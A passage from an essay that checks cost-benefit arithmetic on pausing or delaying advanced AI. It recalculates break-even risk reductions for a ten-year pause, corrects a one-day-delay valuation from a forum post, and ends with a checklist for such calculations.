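Averaging the best decisions from each run is another mistake. Jones finds the best level of spending in each of his 10 million runs as if the inputs were known, and those levels average 8.1% of GDP. A government that must choose without knowing the inputs should instead compare how well each level of spending does on average across all the runs.

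### What evidence would change the verdict?

In the middle case, a perfect forecast of economic growth would barely help a government, because no plausible forecast would change its decision. Better evidence about initial risk could change it, because the decision flips at a risk of 4.6%, close to the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%. Even the middle 90% of estimates from Kauk's language models, 3.5% to 15.8%, fall on both sides of that threshold. Estimates from the newest models vary less than those from older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.5. But this may be because the newer models' training texts overlap more, so it isn't a good reason to use a narrower range.

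Bostrom also models a case in which researchers can test a finished system before deciding when to launch it. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If they ran one test at the outset, a pass would lower the expected risk to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan therefore depends on the test results, with an early launch after repeated passes and a longer wait after failures.

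These tests can identify a terrible system but, as Bostrom notes, they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would help even less near the middle case, because a system with a 4.6% risk would pass about 95% of the time and one with a 10% risk would pass 90% of the time.

Measuring safety progress may be more practical. Researchers could record how often a set of models behaves dangerously, spend a fixed amount of effort making them safer, and test them again in situations the work didn't cover. If a year's effort lowered the rate by only 1% or 2%, the case for a two-year delay would be weak unless the initial risk was very high. A large drop would be encouraging, although methods that work on today's models might fail on superintelligence.

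### The ten-year pause, recalculated

For the LessWrong writer who expects AI in 40 years, a ten-year pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, but it would have to cut the risk by 7.1 points to break even.

The pause causes 570 million deaths and prevents 400 million, so one of those figures would have to be wrong by 30% or more to reverse the result. One commenter thought the result too close to mean anything, because the difference of 200 million deaths was only about 6% of the total, but most of that total is the 2.4 billion people who die before AI arrives on either schedule. The table shows how far each assumption would have to move on its own to reverse the result.

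| Assumption | In the post | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths AI would prevent | 100% | 70% |
| Initial risk, if the pause halves it | 10% | 14% |
| Risk after the pause | 5% | 2.7% |
| Years of life AI would add | Unlimited | 94 |
| Value of humanity's continuation | 2 million lives | 3.4 billion lives |

Several of these changes are plausible. The writer assumes that superintelligence would cure mortality at once. If it only added 20 years to people's lives, the pause would need to reduce the risk of catastrophe by just 2.4 percentage points to break even, and it would easily exceed that.

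The last row comes from the second half of the post, where the writer says that preventing 200 million deaths deserves 100 times as much effort as preventing a painless end to humanity. By that ratio, humanity's continuation is worth 2 million lives. Someone who valued it at a little under half of all the lives on Earth would favor the pause.

The forty-year wait cancels out only because the writer counts everyone who will be alive when AI arrives. The wait matters a great deal for people alive today, since most of them will be old or dead by then. If their death rate starts at 0.75% and rises by 3.8% a year, 49% will be alive in forty years and 33% in fifty. Even if the pause removed the entire risk, it would lower their chance of living to see the launch and surviving it from 44% to 33%.

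### One day for half a billion dollars

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum reaches the opposite conclusion because it makes the opposite omission. It uses estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which imply that donors can save a day of someone's life for about $0.50. By the post's reasoning, if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, delaying it by one day gives each person an expected tenth of a day of life. With the world's population rounded up to 10 billion, that is a billion days of life, worth $0.5 billion at that rate.

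This calculation includes the benefit of postponing a catastrophe but leaves out the harm of postponing cures. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a launch has a 90% chance of going well, so an expected 153,000 of the 170,000 people who die on the extra day would lose whatever life AI could have given them. The table uses an assumed gain of 20 years of life per person and a world population of 8.2 billion.

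| Effect of a one-day delay | Days of life | Value at $0.50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Postpones the catastrophe | +0.82 billion | +$0.41 billion |
| Postpones the cures | −1.12 billion | −$0.56 billion |
| Subtotal | −0.30 billion | −$0.15 billion |
| Makes the catastrophe less likely, at 10% safety progress a year | +4.9 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Total | +4.6 billion | +$2.3 billion |

Adding the missing term makes the delay harmful, but the sum still omits the reduction in risk that the post's writer guesses a delay would bring. That reduction is the largest term of all. Safety progress of only 0.6% a year would be enough for a one-day delay to break even. The writer was therefore probably right to value a delay, but mostly because it would reduce the risk.

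For a one-day delay, the loss from postponing a better world is not negligible next to the risk of dying, though the writer called it negligible. People gain an ordinary day in the 10% of cases where AI would have killed them, and lose a day of improvement in the other 90%. The two effects would cancel out if a successful launch made life just 11% better.

One commenter pointed out a different problem with the dollar figure. It values a day of life at fifty cents, which is what a day costs through the cheapest large charities, but people would pay far more to extend their own lives. At Jones's $250,000 a year, a day is worth about $685. The price affects the size of the total but not its sign. It also doesn't show that anyone could buy a day's delay for $0.5 billion, and the commenter knew of no project ready to provide one.

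### A checklist

These checks apply to any calculation of this kind, whichever side it supports:

1. Find out what the catastrophe is. If some people would survive it, the delay has to reduce its probability by more.
2. Look for the fall in risk in percentage points, and for a reason to expect it. An estimate of the initial risk is not enough.
3. Make sure the sum includes what a delay postpones if AI goes well as well as if it goes badly.
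4. Remove deaths that happen on either schedule, and count every other death or lost dollar once.
5. Check how many years each person loses, and whether the death rate fits the years of the delay.
6. Ask whose lives count, and whether the same people count on both sides.
7. Replace the alternative of never launching with a later launch, if a later launch is possible.
8. Work out how far each input has to move before the verdict flips, then move the initial risk and the rate of safety progress together.
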